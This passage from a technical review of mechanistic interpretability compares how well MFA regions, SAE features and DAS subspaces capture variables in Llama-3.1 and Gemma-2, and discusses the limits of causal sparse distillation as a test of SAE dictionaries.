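The scores by layer are a more serious reason for caution about the city results. In Llama-3.1, MFA scores 82 for continent, 63 for country and 67 for language at the last layer, equal to its best scores. At that layer, the masks on neurons and on SAE features get identical scores, 50.7 for country and 55.9 for language, as would be expected if neither intervention changed anything. A change to the city's token at the last layer can't reach the answer, because there is no later attention layer to carry it there.

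If the late interventions were at the city's token, MFA's 63 and 67 would also be the scores of an unmodified model. They would differ from the other scores only because Shafran and colleagues evaluated MFA on the validation split and took the other scores from the earlier work. That would also explain why one region does as well as many. If the late interventions were instead at the prompt's last token, they could change the answer, and this problem would not arise. Scoring the unmodified model on the same validation examples would settle the question, but until someone reports that score, the near-tie on cities is weak evidence.

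The results for answer position don't have this pattern. In Gemma-2, MFA jumps from 36 at layer 16 to 80 at layer 17 and then declines, as expected if the model wrote the position into the state at that point. MFA recovers 56% of DAS's lead over the SAE in Gemma-2 but only 19% in Llama-3.1, and both percentages are imprecise because there were so few test questions. On the task with the largest gap, every method that didn't train its directions on outputs still falls well short of DAS.

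Shafran and colleagues also ran a steering test without a learned mask. They moved a state part of the way towards the centre of an MFA region and compared the result with adding an SAE feature. MFA's median score was about twice the SAE's in Gemma-2 and a third higher in Llama-3.1, although one Llama layer was an exception. The test used public SAEs and MFAs trained on general text, so the difference in training data can't be the main reason for the gap. But the graders judged each method on descriptions of its own regions or features, so MFA may have scored higher because its concepts were easier to express.

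### Rebuilding a trained subspace from SAE features

Two papers from 2026 describe another way to test an SAE, called causal sparse distillation, which starts from a subspace that DAS has already found. It trains a student, which can use only a small number of features from an existing SAE, to imitate the DAS intervention (the teacher). The score is the share of the teacher's effect that the student recovers.

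*A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces* reports that, on synthetic data where the right features are known, the procedure identified them perfectly even when other features were correlated with them, while a learned mask and difference-in-means failed. The earlier benchmarks rely on learned masks, so a low score for the masked SAE may mean that the mask picked the wrong features even though the right ones were in the dictionary.

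In Gemma and Qwen models, recovery varied widely from site to site. *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces* reports that two properties of the SAE's dictionary together explain 89% of the variance in held-out cases. These are how closely its directions align with the DAS subspace and roughly how many dimensions those directions effectively span. Model size alone predicts recovery worse than always guessing the average. Even in a 27-billion-parameter model, a few SAE features could not reproduce the DAS subspace well at one site.

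High recovery is also limited evidence that the dictionary contains the relevant variable. On RAVEL, randomly chosen SAE features could sometimes match the selected ones, possibly because an intervention that changes nothing already scores well there. If recovery were a ratio of raw accuracies, doing nothing would "recover" 79% of the DAS score for country in Llama-3.1 (about 51 versus 64). On multiple-choice questions, the selected features did better than random ones at some sites, which is stronger evidence.

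Low recovery could mean that the SAE lacks part of the variable or that the DAS subspace contains something besides the variable, and these explanations support opposite sides of the dispute. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's two-dimensional example, the variable lies along the first coordinate. Patching along that coordinate has an effect of 1, as does patching the whole state, but patching along the strongest direction has an effect of 1.207. If DAS found that strongest direction and the SAE had a feature exactly along the first coordinate, the feature would match the variable perfectly but recover only 83% of the DAS direction's effect.

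Suppose instead that DAS finds the first coordinate exactly, and the SAE captures only 83% of the change along it. Recovery is again 83%, but this time the error comes from the SAE. The alignment between the SAE and the DAS subspace doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it can fall either when the SAE misses the variable or when the DAS subspace deviates from it.

In this example, whole-state patching would separate the two cases, because its effect equals the SAE's in the first case and the teacher's in the second. On real models, researchers could make the same comparison on country prompts where the answer should change. Alternatively, they could retrain the teacher to match the whole state's effect and then repeat the distillation. If recovery rose, part of the original loss came from the teacher. DAS has its largest lead on answer position, but neither step would work there when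 the two questions use different letters, because whole-state patching is then not a fair reference.
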